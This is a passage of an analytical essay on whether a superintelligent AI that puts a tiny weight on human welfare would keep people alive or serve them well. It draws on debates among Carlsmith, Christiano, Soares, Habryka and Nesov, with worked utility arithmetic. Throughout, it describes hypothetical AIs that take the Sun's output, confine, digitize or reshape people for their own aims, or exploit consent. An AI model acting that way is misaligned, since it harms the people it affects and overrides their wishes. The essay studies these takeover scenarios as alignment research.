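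Carlsmith is very skeptical that the coherence theorems tell us much about real agents. In a 2025 essay replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes someone who refuses to lie now even though this will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. This person doesn't minimize even their own lying, yet their preferences at any one time need not be circular. We could say that they maximize a utility function that changes from moment to moment, which the theorems don't rule out. Carlsmith also thinks that the losses from inconsistent preferences may be too small to matter much, and that someone who wants to be more effective might gain more from going to the gym than from making their preferences more consistent.

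Carlsmith's essay on getting AIs to follow instructions safely proposes that safe motivations could apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes. An honest person, for example, rules out statements that aren't honest enough and chooses among the rest for other reasons. They don't look for the most honest thing they could say.

Carlsmith thinks a filter can tolerate a slightly wrong concept better than a maximizer can. He compares recognizing cats in photographs with creating the most catlike image possible. A model with an odd concept of a cat can still sort photographs well, but the oddness may matter much more in the second task. When Carlsmith asked image models for a maximally catlike picture, they produced reasonable cats. However, he leans toward a different test, searching directly for the input that a network rates as most likely to be a cat. The two tests resemble value-child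 and evaluation-child, since only the direct search aims at the rating itself.

An AI whose kindness worked as a filter would reject actions that harm people and choose among the rest based on what helped its project. It would have no reason to create digital minds that feel constant pleasure, because creating them wouldn't make any other action less harmful.

But a filter works only if it has enough weight. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea for AIs, so he expects any such rule to have a finite weight, and an AI with enough to gain will break it. Suppose a plan loses a total of a trillionth of a point for depriving everyone on Earth of sunlight, and the project is worth one point if it gets all the Sun's output and proportionally less if it gets less. The sunlight that reaches Earth is then worth about 450 trillionths of a point to the project, which is more than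 the penalty, so the AI takes it.

If an AI's concern for people takes the form of a rule against harming them, a small weight does make that concern weak, which is bad for people. The AI in the earlier example put the same weight on an outcome and still spent 380 terawatts on people. A rule against harming people doesn't lead the AI to set aside resources for them, and the AI follows it only if the rule outweighs what the AI would gain by breaking it.

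The AI might also find an equally harmful action that its rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest problems for his proposal, and thinks it is worse when the AI has many routes to power. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, than about superintelligences, which he would rather not build with motivations this strange. His argument therefore offers little reassurance about an AI that controls the Sun.

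### Whether such a value would last

Turner expects that many minds made up of shards would end up maximizing expected utility. Suppose an AI likes both dogs and diamonds, and its fondness for dogs makes it daydream at work. It ends up with fewer diamonds and, because it does worse in general, fewer dogs too. Both values then give it reason to reorganize its mind so that they stop interfering with each other.

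He finds this less worrying than it sounds, because the AI would choose its utility function by considering the outcomes. If it could foresee that a function would lead to a universe half full of doglike squiggles and half full of diamondlike ones, it would reject that function based on its original values. A commenter replied that an AI guided by those values might still choose badly, or choose a function that suited itself but not people. Competition might also force AIs to become maximizers before they were ready.

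A slight kindness might survive this process as a small term in the final utility function, because concern for people competes with the AI's stronger values mostly for resources. Turner expects an AI to compromise between values that compete only for resources. For instance, an AI that wants both staples and diamonds might make them out of different kinds of comets. He is less sure about a value that directly opposes stronger ones, as a taste for mocking rivals opposes kindness.

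The AI would then have something like U = A + wH after all, and it would search for the highest H that its budget could buy. Kindness would at least have had a say in choosing H while it still worked as it does in a nice person. At a weight of a trillionth, it might not have had much of one. (Oliver Habryka, another participant in the 2023 thread, expects the idea of kindness itself to change under reflection.)

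Another commenter under Soares's post expects the final utility function to come mostly from the one or few values most closely tied to the reasoning used in reflection, such as curiosity or a drive for power. The commenter feels an urge to eat ice cream when they see it, but doesn't expect to decide on reflection that eating ice cream is morally valuable. They see the urge as just a quirk to plan around, and an AI might come to see a slight urge to help people the same way.

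Another participant in that discussion pointed out that reflection is a situation like any other, so developers could train an AI while it reflects and reward it for reaching the conclusions they want. That might make kindness a more reliable result of the AI's reflection than training on ordinary tasks would. But if such training succeeded, the AI might give people more than a trillionth of its concern.

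## The view that a small kindness, strongly pursued, could serve people well

The AI could still serve people well if it is a maximizer that searches everything it could do with its 380 terawatts for the highest H. The AI that chose digital minds in the earlier example would have spent its whole budget on people if its H had scored their lives highly enough. Just as patients want a surgeon who tries hard, people should want an AI to search hard if it is looking for the right thing.

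The outcome then depends on what H refers to. Take a widower who misses his wife. One AI has an H that scores how close each human comes to a state the AI considers ideal, such as constant contentment, so it removes his grief. Another AI's H counts how many wishes come true, so when he says one night that he wishes he could forget her, it erases his memories of her. A third AI's H scores how far existing people get what they want, including how they want others to help them. He would be horrified to lose either his grief or his memories, so both treatments score badly, and this AI finds him some company or leaves him in peace.

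All three AIs could give humans the same trillionth and search equally hard. With the third H, a harder search makes the AI better at finding out what he would hate.

### The exchange between Christiano and Soares

Christiano and Soares debated in 2023 whether a slightly kind AI would have something like the third H. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) reprints most of what they wrote.

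Christiano's first example was how people treat cows. He argued that people care a little about actual cows getting what cows want, and about not doing things to them that the cows would find perverse if they understood. This is more than a taste for how cows look, which specially designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy better. People do kill cows, but only when they gain something by it. Christiano thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents happened to exist.

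Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive today would enjoy their future. But he thought there were many ways to satisfy preferences and that most of them would go badly. For instance, an AI might grant everybody's wishes, leaving only the most careful people alive and well. He also asked whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

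An AI could judge what people want by their choices, by what they say, or by what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky calls the last of these coherent extrapolated volition. Soares accepted that an AI could work out which standard people would consider correct, but he doubted that it would happen to care about that one.

He also questioned whether humans themselves are pseudokind. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilization, we would also teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes.

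Christiano replied that ordinary helpers try another plan if the creatures they want to help really dislike the first one. Most people would ask them, learn that they don't want to be murdered, and not murder them. He allowed that some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, might help people in a way that most would find as bad as murder. He thinks this is unusual, and that it is misleading to treat help without murder as a rare and precise achievement.

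Soares said he was picturing creatures with inconsistent preferences who endorse each step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start, rather than creatures who disliked the help.

Christiano answered that the question was whether the helper brings about something the creatures consider as bad as death, and that avoiding this doesn't require extrapolating anyone's volition. In practice, people who try to respect someone's preferences usually respect that person's autonomy and current wishes, and he thinks this is enough to avoid killing everyone.

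Soares still thought it would be easy to wreck people by giving them power before wisdom. He noted that lots of teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might commit to one permanently if they could. But the exchange made it seem more plausible to him that an AI with more or less random values would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He put the support for this at one in a thousand or more, but said he hadn't settled on a figure. He didn't concede that these people would be well off.

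### When people agree to every step

Christiano and Soares were partly applying different tests. Christiano asked whether people would find the outcome as bad as death, while Soares asked whether it would go well by the standards people would have reached if they had reflected at the start. An AI could produce an outcome that people didn't find as bad as death but that still fell short of those standards.

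Suppose an AI offers to reduce someone's capacity for boredom by a tenth. They accept, enjoy the result, and accept again. After thirty rounds they have about four percent of that capacity left and are happy to watch a wall all day. They agreed every time and disliked nothing the AI did to them, but they might well have refused the first offer if they had seen how the thirtieth would leave them.

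Asking permission at every round doesn't prevent this, but an AI that cared about what people want could describe the thirtieth round before starting the first. A powerful AI would be good at predicting that round, so its strength helps as long as H scores outcomes by what people want beforehand. If H used what they want afterward, the highest-scoring plan could be to change everyone so that they want something easy to provide.

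Consent has a similar weakness. If H counted how often people said yes, it would reward the AI for becoming extremely persuasive. The AI in Christiano's argument asks people questions to learn what they want. Their answers are only evidence of that, so it would have no more reason to talk them into saying yes than a doctor has to talk a patient out of reporting a pain.

One commenter on the exchange thought that respect for what others want could extend to every level of their wants. If the commenter can care about what an alien wants, they can also care about how the alien would change its mind. To the commenter, doing right by someone means doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me".

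Another commenter gave a reason to doubt that an AI would learn to care in this way. The commenter argued that for thousands of years, people who received bad care have objected to it, often with enough power to make their carers listen. Philosophers and scientists built on those complaints. A medieval person with a superintelligence's power would probably make their loved ones miserable, however much they loved them. On this account, people consult those they help partly because, for a very long time, they faced consequences if they didn't. Nobody could impose such consequences on an AI that controls the Sun. However, an AI that had already picked up the habit of consulting people from human writing might keep it without them.

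### Whether the idea of kindness survives reflection

Habryka raised a different objection to Christiano. He thought an AI at roughly human level might share the ordinary concept of kindness, though he considered even this unlikely. He didn't expect the concept to remain coherent once the AI had become far more powerful and had thought about it much harder.

Habryka expects the meaning of "the preferences of existing weak agents" to become unclear, and he thinks each word in the phrase rests on hidden assumptions. He compares it to the wish to have a continuous stream of consciousness with a good past and a good future. That wish is clear enough today, but it would be much less clear to people who could copy themselves, edit their memories and run slightly altered versions of themselves. As a result, kindness might no longer mean favoring minds that happen to exist over minds that could exist.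 Habryka thinks it more likely than not that he would reach that view himself.

An AI that got there might be kind to what Habryka calls a superstimuli-human. A superstimulus exaggerates something and triggers a stronger response than the original, as sweets do compared with fruit. The AI would have some ideal of a human and find it a much better object of kindness than anyone alive. For a language model, he suggested, the ideal might be a mind even better than people are at producing internet text, though he called this example very speculative. He doubts he would recognize many such beings as human. This is the first kind of H again, but the AI reaches it by thinking about kindness rather than because its training left it with a crude measure.

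Another participant was less worried and would bet that these optimized humans would still be people in the ways that matter. Even if they were, that would not help anyone the AI had replaced with an optimized human.

Christiano asked whether Habryka meant that humans, too, would destroy existing creatures and replace them with something better if they thought for long enough. Christiano didn't believe people would lose 99 percent of their kindness to existing agents that way. Habryka said this missed his point. He imagined someone from a premodern society who finds it strange that future people do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those future people do nothing because they no longer think "gods" refers to anything real, not because they have become harsh. A powerful AI might come to think the same about "what humans want".

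Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought it implausible that people would give up on existing humans after reflecting. He expected most humans and most aliens to want to preserve existing beings who would rather not die. He also thought many agents would make trades or binding commitments before they finished reflecting, so preferences they later lost could still matter.

Another participant argued that agents won't go through with reflection if they can predict that it will end in something horrifying to them, so an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development toward something recognizably kind. Habryka replied that the AI's reflection would horrify him even though it wouldn't horrify the AI. He gave the example of people who have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. They endorse how they got there, but he finds their conclusion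 deeply horrifying.

Habryka's answer seems right if the AI's starting kindness already differs from what people want. But an AI that begins by caring about what existing people want can use their reactions as a guide. If they would hate a conclusion it reaches, it has a reason by its own standards not to adopt that conclusion, though the reason might not be a strong one if only a trillionth of its concern is for people.

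A separate reply to Habryka was that different kinds of kindness may still lead to many of the same choices. Someone who wants to be kind to fish might care about how the fish feel, about keeping them in something like their natural habitat, or about not interfering with them. Whichever they care about, they can probably find a better option than killing the fish. Here is a similar example about people, with invented scores out of ten.

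| Option | Pleasure | Familiar life | Not interfering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everyone in constant pleasure | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Give people a protected homeland | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7.7 |

Killing everyone ranks last on all three readings of kindness. An AI that stayed equally unsure among them would choose the homeland, but one that settled on pleasure would choose constant pleasure. So the argument gives fairly good reason to expect people to survive, as long as H still favors those who already exist. It gives weaker reason to expect them to live well, because that depends on whether the AI weighs several readings or maximizes one.

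### Leaving people alone

Vladimir Nesov, who also took part in the 2023 thread, suggested that the first approximation to pseudokindness is not to intervene. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed region, give it some resources, and let it run indefinitely. Nesov thinks preferences and optimization are the wrong terms for describing pseudokindness because they keep drawing attention to ways of influencing people to avoid missing any value. He would rather ask which options an AI could offer people without manipulating them.

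A completely closed region would be a bit bleak, so Nesov also wants to know which outside influences a person can meet without being corrupted. Researchers study this question as "boundaries" or "membranes". The AI safety researcher Davidad wrote in 2023 that his favorite aim for an AI was then to defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings, which he considers far less ambitious than pursuing human values. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his comment and other work on the idea.

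In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov argues that a superintelligence could aim not to coerce anyone and pursue that aim as thoroughly as any other. It would let people and their societies persist because they already existed, rather than because they were the best things it could make. He thinks a superintelligent order could resemble physics, which governs every detail of people's lives without overriding their will.

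He therefore expects that an AI that endorsed human welfare only slightly would give people very little matter but the best life possible with it. Superintelligent planning would take almost no extra resources. He does not think factory farming shows what to expect, because hens suffer as a side effect of people wanting their eggs, and a mature superintelligence would have no use for people. People would still lose something enormous, because with so few resources nobody could ever grow to match the most powerful AIs, and in the very distant future human civilization would have to shrink or end sooner.

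This reply to the chicken argument removes one reason for an AI to treat people badly, but an AI with a flawed H could still treat them badly for what it considered their own good.

An AI that maximizes "leave them alone" could still trap people, even though the goal has a ceiling and so looks safer to maximize than pleasure. An AI that interferes with nobody can't interfere any less, but as the example of the pink car showed, a maximizer can keep trying to become more certain after it reaches the maximum. It might build a wall around the region to make sure that nothing ever got in, and the people inside could never leave.

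The AI would also need a definition of interfering. In one discussion of boundaries, someone asked about destroying all of a person's food without touching their body, or enclosing their house in concrete while they were inside. Taking the Earth's sunlight would similarly harm people without touching them. The reply was that a boundary might include a person's property. That would help, but an AI with a tiny budget would score higher on its own H if the boundary stopped at the skin.

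If the AI also defended people's boundaries against one another, it could do so most reliably by keeping everyone apart. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a similar scenario on the If Anyone Builds It site, in which an AI separates people so that they can't kill each other, then grants each person wishes within an energy limit. All but the most cautious people ruin their minds or their lives.

If the AI did not defend the people inside the closed region, nobody would stop a plague or a tyrant there. In the example of the digitized society that ends up under a permanent dictator, an AI has left the society alone. Nesov himself says that a closed region can go wrong without outside influence, and gives the example of people today building dangerous AI.

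With a weight of a trillionth on human welfare, an AI wouldn't give up enough of the Sun's output to keep the Earth lit, so it couldn't leave people where they are. It would have to move or digitize everyone, which is about as large an intervention as there could be. A billionth of the Sun's output would be about twice the sunlight the Earth receives. Christiano drew the line in a similar place. He thought that at a trillionth, whether an AI might store people's brains and run them later was an important question, but that at a billionth people needn't die at all.

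Nesov accepts that an AI sparing enough with resources might not even digitize people. It might instead restart humanity later, using genetic data, internet archives and an initial society of AIs that pretended to be human. He points out that this would kill everyone now alive while preserving the future of humanity. That outcome would score well if H referred to humanity and very badly if H referred to the people who exist.

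So non-intervention has harmful extremes, but they mostly involve confinement, neglect and the harm people do to each other. An AI that really aimed not to interfere would have no reason to put anyone in constant pleasure. Many people would probably prefer the risks of non-intervention to the risk of an AI changing them to improve them.

### Making people's own values the target

Carlsmith uses "value fragility" for the claim that, when two agents have slightly different values, a future that one optimizes intensely will be worth very little to the other. He thinks some niceness can fairly easily make this claim false, where niceness means that one agent places some intrinsic value on how things go by the other's values.

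In the formula U = A + wH, this means letting H be people's own ranking of outcomes, so the AI has no separate picture of a good human life that could be slightly wrong. When it searches for the highest H it can achieve with the resources it gives to people, it finds what they themselves would most prefer within that limit. Even a trillionth of the available resources might be enough to give people most of what they want, since a person with a home, good health and enough energy may already have it. Carlsmith points out that it would do little for someone whose values demand a large part of the universe.

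He sets other conditions. The AI must think it worthwhile to do anything for people at all, since someone who wishes every ant well may still never act on that wish. The AI must also know how to be nice to people effectively, want to be nice in that particular way, and not let its own tastes affect how it treats them.

Carlsmith takes "people's own values" to mean the values they would hold after reflection. People can reflect in more than one way, and he and Habryka disagree about how much the results would differ. Habryka thinks the process is so chaotic that he might disagree even with other humans about where kindness ends up. Carlsmith's best guess is that small variations on the same person would often reach the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various humans would choose after reflecting were pretty great. If Carlsmith is right, an AI could get the details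 of the process somewhat wrong and still arrive at roughly what people want.

### How narrow the target is

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they argue that an AI has to care about people in precisely the right way to give them anything good. They think this narrow target would be easy to miss even before the AI's other aims altered its concern for people.

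In a thought experiment that they don't consider a likely future, a superintelligence has every human value except a liking for novelty, and it repeats the same best day forever. They also list ways an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still get it wrong. It might grant any wish, so that humanity lasts only until somebody wishes it gone. It might satisfy people's spite and desire for revenge along with their love. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change but quietly steer how. They think we seldom think of these cases because we usually deal with other humans, who share most of our values without having to mention them.

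A list like this shows that the target can be missed, but not how narrow it is. Someone could easily list a hundred ways to bake a terrible cake, even though most cakes are fine. The important question is how many of these failures would remain if the AI asked people first, a habit Christiano considers ordinary.

An AI that kept asking people what they wanted would probably avoid quite a few of these bad outcomes. Hardly anyone would agree to a rule that let one person's wish kill everybody, and the victims of revenge would object to it. The AI would notice when later generations found the values of the 2020s stifling. People might also tell it that they don't want to repeat the same day forever.

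But asking people wouldn't reveal slow steering, because those who had already been steered might be happy with the result. It also wouldn't help an AI that had the wrong idea of whom to ask, like the one that counts nearly all living things as people. Christiano treats asking as part of what it normally means to care about what somebody wants, but Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that it is one more thing the AI's idea of caring has to include, and so is part of the narrow target.

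They accept that the target needn't contain every human value. In principle, one could build an AI that cared about whatever humans are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser and knew more. This would be far easier than listing people's desires and weighing each one. But they think it would still require many judgments about what matters, including who counts as humanity, and they don't expect today's AI training methods to get those judgments right.

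Almost none of these failures depends on how much the AI cares. If the AI that counts nearly all living things as people gave them half of its concern instead of a trillionth, it would devote far more resources to making nematodes' lives good.

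## The view that other aims reshape the small one

One way an AI could fail people does depend on how much it cares about them. If something else the AI wants goes slightly better when people live one way rather than another, it has a reason to alter them, and a trillionth of its concern may not be enough to stop it. This reason doesn't arise in the budget view, where the AI's project goes equally well whichever design it picks for people, once it has fixed what it will spend on them.

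Let y stand for any design the AI could choose. It now picks the y that maximizes

A(y) + wH(y)

and the weight affects the choice of design directly.

An AI might have to choose between two designs that use the same resources. Design P leaves people much as they are, scores 1.0 on H, and adds nothing to A, the AI's main aim. Design Q alters people in some way that suits the AI, scores 0.6 on H, and adds d to A. If H has weight w, P is worth w in total and Q is worth d + 0.6w, so the AI prefers Q whenever d is more than 0.4w.

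| Weight | Q wins if it adds more than | In power, if A rises in proportion to the power the project gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 40 percent of the Sun's output |
| 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 percent of the Sun's output |
| 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 152 terawatts |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 152 gigawatts |

An AI that cared about people as much as about its project would alter them only for an enormous gain to the project. If the weight w on human welfare is a trillionth, a gain of 4 × 10⁻¹³ is enough. More generally, for a gain of d, the AI will accept any loss of welfare smaller than d/w. If d is greater than w, it would let welfare H fall from 1 to 0.

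An AI would usually have more than two designs to choose from. Suppose it can alter people by any amount t between 0 and 1, which adds dt to the project and lowers H to 1 − t². The best t is then d/(2w), up to the maximum of 1. If d is a tenth of w, the AI alters people very slightly and H falls only to 0.9975. If d equals w, H falls to 0.75, and if d is twice w, H falls to zero. So any gain leads to some alteration, but the alteration is small if d is much smaller than w.

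A small weight therefore makes welfare easy to distort. The AI gives up some welfare for its other aims, so it doesn't choose the design with the most welfare. But it still searches every design for the highest total score across all its aims, and it may change people drastically to get it.

The distortion could help people by accident. If H counted only pleasure, and the project happened to go better with alert, active people around, the project would give the AI a reason not to drug them. But there is no general reason to expect an AI's other aims to correct the mistakes in its H.

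### Something better close by

Soares made a version of this argument in a 2023 reply to Christiano. He said that an AI could easily fail to spend even a trillionth of its resources on a goal X if it liked something close to X better, because it might as well spend those resources on that instead.

He made this point when he said he would rather spend five dollars teaching fish about friendship than satisfying their preferences. His concern for fish may be why he spends anything on them, but his other values, including his love of friendship, affect how he spends the same five dollars.

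Soares expected Christiano to suggest that people who met a young alien civilization could make two copies of it, if that took few enough resources, then grant one copy its wishes and teach the other about friendship. Soares was skeptical. The AI in the example wouldn't do this either, because if each copy's score adds to the total, Q is the better choice for both copies.

Another participant said they would first ask themselves whether they would appreciate aliens teaching them to value something they had never heard of. This is a decent safeguard, and many people would see it as part of kindness. But in an AI, this check would have to outweigh whatever the AI stood to gain by skipping it.

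Soares thinks that when humans want to do right by weaker creatures, they also want to steer how those creatures develop, so humans can be kind without being pseudokind. An AI's other values would probably be much stranger than a love of friendship, and at that point in the exchange he mostly expected them to lead to people dying rather than being altered. He hadn't tried to quantify this and wasn't sure he would put the probability above 90 percent.

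Christiano doesn't really address this in his case for slight kindness, and he found it totally plausible that an AI would have preferences about people that conflicted with those people's own preferences. Another participant had asked why an AI that put a trillionth of its concern on protecting weak agents wouldn't also put a trillionth on enjoying power over others, or on watching its enemies suffer. Christiano answered that spite doesn't help an AI during training, so training should select for it far less than evolution did in humans. The other participant thought spite might still develop if developers trained AIs against one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice.

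The rival preference can be innocuous, though. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Such an AI is misaligned in a strict sense, but hardly anyone would fear it if it also cared a lot about people. Suppose instead that it gives human welfare a weight of a trillionth, and values everyone drinking green tea at half a trillionth of a point. It would then change people to make them drink the tea even if the change took away two-fifths of their welfare, because it would count that loss as only 0.4 trillionths of a point.

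The same paper distinguishes two ways in which an AI's values could be dangerously wrong. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI sees much less harm than it should in some ways of disempowering humanity. In "rapid swamping", the AI values some other goal so much that a feasible amount of progress on that goal outweighs the harm. In a sum like A + wH, the two are equivalent, because the choice between P and Q depends only on the ratio of d to w.

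### Editing what one wants to preserve

In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky argued on the If Anyone Builds It site that an AI's small preferences are not independent of its other preferences, and that the others would probably modify and distort the small ones. They argued that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, answers the hope that AIs will protect people the way conservationists protect endangered species.

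People protect some species more than others. They campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog got little attention until they died out. We might also want to change some species. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out, which is extremely painful for the host. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that, with good enough technology, we would at least alter the larvae to give their hosts an anesthetic, or have the flies lay their eggs in plants instead.

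An AI with a humanlike urge to preserve things might preserve humans but find some of our states of mind as abhorrent as we find the screwworm's habits. It might breed people who can't feel loneliness, or who have no music. Soares and Yudkowsky offer this as a secondary argument, since they don't expect an AI to have that urge.

The comparison shows that someone can sincerely want to preserve a thing and still want to change it a lot. But people would edit the screwworm because they care strongly about the animals it eats. To want to change people, an AI would need a comparable preference about how they feel or behave. If its only aim besides human welfare were to compute digits of pi, it wouldn't mind whether people had music.

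Conservationists also mostly care about species, not what individual flies want. To them, a screwworm edited to lay its eggs in plants might still count as a screwworm. Somebody who cared about what each fly wanted might see the edit as a serious loss.

A commenter in the later debate over whether AIs would be slightly nice thought an AI might reshape the idea of niceness itself. Niceness is made up of simpler ideas, so a powerful AI could take it apart and put together something new that satisfied its sense of niceness just as well and suited its other values better. The commenter compared this to a person who loves their country's culture and could rewrite it in every detail. That person would keep what they liked and change much of the rest, and others who had loved the original might find the result abhorrent. Similarly, many people who love dogs would make them prettier, more obedient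 and less messy, and some people would replace wild animals with robots.

Part of this argument doesn't depend on a small weight. If the rebuilt version scores 1.0 on H, the AI loses nothing by choosing it, so any gain to the project is enough to justify the choice at any weight. An AI that gave people half its concern would still set every trait that H ignores to whatever suited its project. A small weight makes this worse because the AI will also accept designs that score lower on H. For a gain of 5 × 10⁻¹³, an AI would give up at most a trillionth of a point of welfare if its weight on H were one half, but as much as half a point if the weight were a trillionth.

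The commenter allowed one exception, which was that most people wouldn't take their friends apart and rebuild them, even with godlike power. But the commenter didn't expect an AI to care about people as friends. Someone else hoped that this kind of care might be simple enough for an AI to learn easily, with one agent's utility function including a link to another's. A third person objected that human friendship is more complicated, because it can end after a betrayal and involves judging how useful the other person is as an ally. We might prefer an AI to have the simpler version, but then human friendship is no longer evidence that it arises naturally.

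### If H is about what existing people want

If H measures how far existing people get what they want, most edits count as losses. Almost nobody wants an AI to remove their ability to enjoy music, so a design that did this might score close to 0 instead of 0.6.

This raises the gain that the AI needs before it will alter people from 0.4w to about w, which is only two and a half times as much. As long as H runs from 0 to 1, even a perfect H can't protect people when altering them would add more than w to another aim. H would protect people better if unwanted edits scored far below zero. At a score of −1,000, the AI would need a gain of about 1,000w. But the AI would then care a thousand times more about preventing such edits than about anything good it could do for people.

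So this reply works only if H is good and rival aims gain very little from changing people. Greenblatt thinks they probably would gain little. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he counts it as death if an AI changes someone without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brain to approve of the AI. He says an extremely small motive to keep people alive probably wouldn't do much to stop an AI that actively wanted to kill or transform them. But he guesses that, if misaligned AIs take over, such desires add only about an 8 percent chance of mass deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

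Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might well pick up odd preferences about them. Greenblatt expects that on reflection, the AI would probably settle on something less specific than wanting the people now alive to be in a particular state. That seems plausible, but the AI's kindness might be lost in the same way, because wanting to give existing people what they want is also rather specific.

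### Keeping people separate from the project

An AI could also try to separate the two aims by giving people a protected region and leaving it alone, as Nesov proposes. This works only if the project hardly needs that region. At a weight of a trillionth, that rules out the Earth, because its sunlight is worth too much to the project.

Even an AI that could afford to leave people on the Earth, as it could at a weight of a billionth, might choose not to. If moving everyone elsewhere still scored 0.6, the AI would need to gain only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to prefer it, and the Earth's sunlight is worth 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the project. (The budget view can account for this case, since one design simply costs more than the other.)

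An AI that could reach other galaxies would lose a much smaller share of its resources. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of them. Keeping people alive in some other way would use even less, and most of that loss would come from slightly delaying the AI's expansion. Greenblatt has also said that the AI would lose very little by giving humans a whole star a few decades later, compared with what it would lose from that delay. So people might be in the project's way only at the beginning, although that is also when the AI would decide what to do with them.

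A protected region makes the aims separable only if nothing else the AI values depends on what happens there. If the AI dislikes human loneliness, it will dislike loneliness inside the region too, however far away the region is. It might be able to satisfy some of its other preferences about people elsewhere. If it only wanted some people to drink green tea, it could create a few who did and leave everyone else alone, but if it wanted everybody to drink green tea, it would have to change the people in the region as well.

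*Gains from trade through compromise*, an essay on cooperation between people with different values, describes a deal that looks a lot like design Q. In its example, animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists want to keep nature as it is. They could agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and to keep some copies of everything. Each side might then get 60 percent of what it wanted, compared with an average of 50 percent if they fought.

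The ecologists get such good terms because they might have won. If a mind settled conflicts among its values in the same way, a value with a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning would fare better under almost any deal than in a contest. Kindness might still get 60 percent if the other values lost practically nothing as a result, but it would have no bargaining power to secure that share.

### Whether altering people would gain the AI anything

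The argument would matter much less if d were nearly always close to zero, and Soares and Yudkowsky give some support to the idea that it is. They repeat in the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem. If so, edited humans probably aren't either. An AI that wanted work done would build machines to do it and would gain little by turning people into slightly better workers.

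The arithmetic supports this at a weight of a trillionth. Q has to add 152 terawatts, or 19 kilowatts for each of eight billion people, which is about 190 times the power a human body uses. It is hard to see how an altered person could be worth that much more than an unaltered one to an AI that could build a machine for the same job. But this argument works only if the benefit is small compared with the weight. At a weight of 10⁻¹⁵, Q would have to add only 19 watts per person.

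Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses a similar question about groups of people with different moral views. Sometimes the same resources can serve two groups' views. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise, which the essay calls a "hybrid good". But if each group wants more and more of some highly particular thing, a hybrid probably won't achieve much more than if each group used its own resources for itself. Design Q is also a hybrid good. If the AI's project needs one exact arrangement of matter, no version of humanity is likely to come close to it, and the AI does better to keep people and the project apart.

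Forethought also points out that similar values can be harder to combine than very different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could probably find a better compromise with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

By the same reasoning, people may have less to fear from an AI that wants something unrelated to people, such as more digits of pi, than from one with strong opinions about how humans should live. The first might take the Earth's sunlight, but it would have no reason to change what people are like. An AI that learned most of what it knows from human writing could easily end up with opinions about people.

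No one knows how often an AI's other aims would give it a reason to alter people. Cross and colleagues' model has the same gap. It shows that catastrophe is possible, but they can't calculate its probability without assuming how likely each set of AI values is. If an AI gives human welfare a weight of a trillionth, even a very faint preference about how people should live could be enough reason to alter them.

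## Whether effort falls with weight

The AI in the worked example finds the digital minds however small its weight on human welfare, because it can look through every design without using energy. But a real search uses energy, and an AI that cares about people a trillionth as much as about its project would mostly rather spend that energy on the project. It might stop looking early and settle for an ordinary design.

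An AI that puts a small weight on human welfare may or may not pursue it weakly, depending on how the AI turns its preferences into choices. The formula U = A + wH is compatible with several choice rules, and under some of them a small weight makes the AI's search for ways to improve human welfare much weaker.

### When every look costs energy

Suppose the AI draws designs for people at random, scores each one on H, and keeps the best. The scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and examining one design lowers U by c points. After N designs, the best score is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, so each design examined adds less than the one before.

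One more look adds about wσ/(N√(2 ln N)) to U. The AI stops when this falls to c, and by then it has examined about

N = wσ / (c√(2 ln N))

designs. The square root changes so slowly that N is nearly proportional to w. An AI with a trillionth of the weight therefore examines roughly a trillionth as many designs.

The best score falls much less. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, warn that √(2 ln N) is too high unless N is extremely large. For a million draws it gives 5.26 standard deviations, but the true figure is 4.86. They offer a much better approximation, the score that a single draw has a 0.56/N chance of beating, which gives 4.87.

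The table uses their approximation for the large numbers. It assumes that examining one design takes 100 joules, about what a human body uses in a second. A is the share of the AI's energy that goes to the project, and one standard deviation of H counts as one point.

| Energy the AI controls | Designs examined at w = 1 | Best score | Designs examined at w = 10⁻¹² | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
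| The Sun's output for a billion years | about 10⁴⁰ | 13.4 | about 10²⁸ | 11.1 |
| One gigawatt for a year | about 4 × 10¹³ | 7.6 | about 110 | 2.5 |
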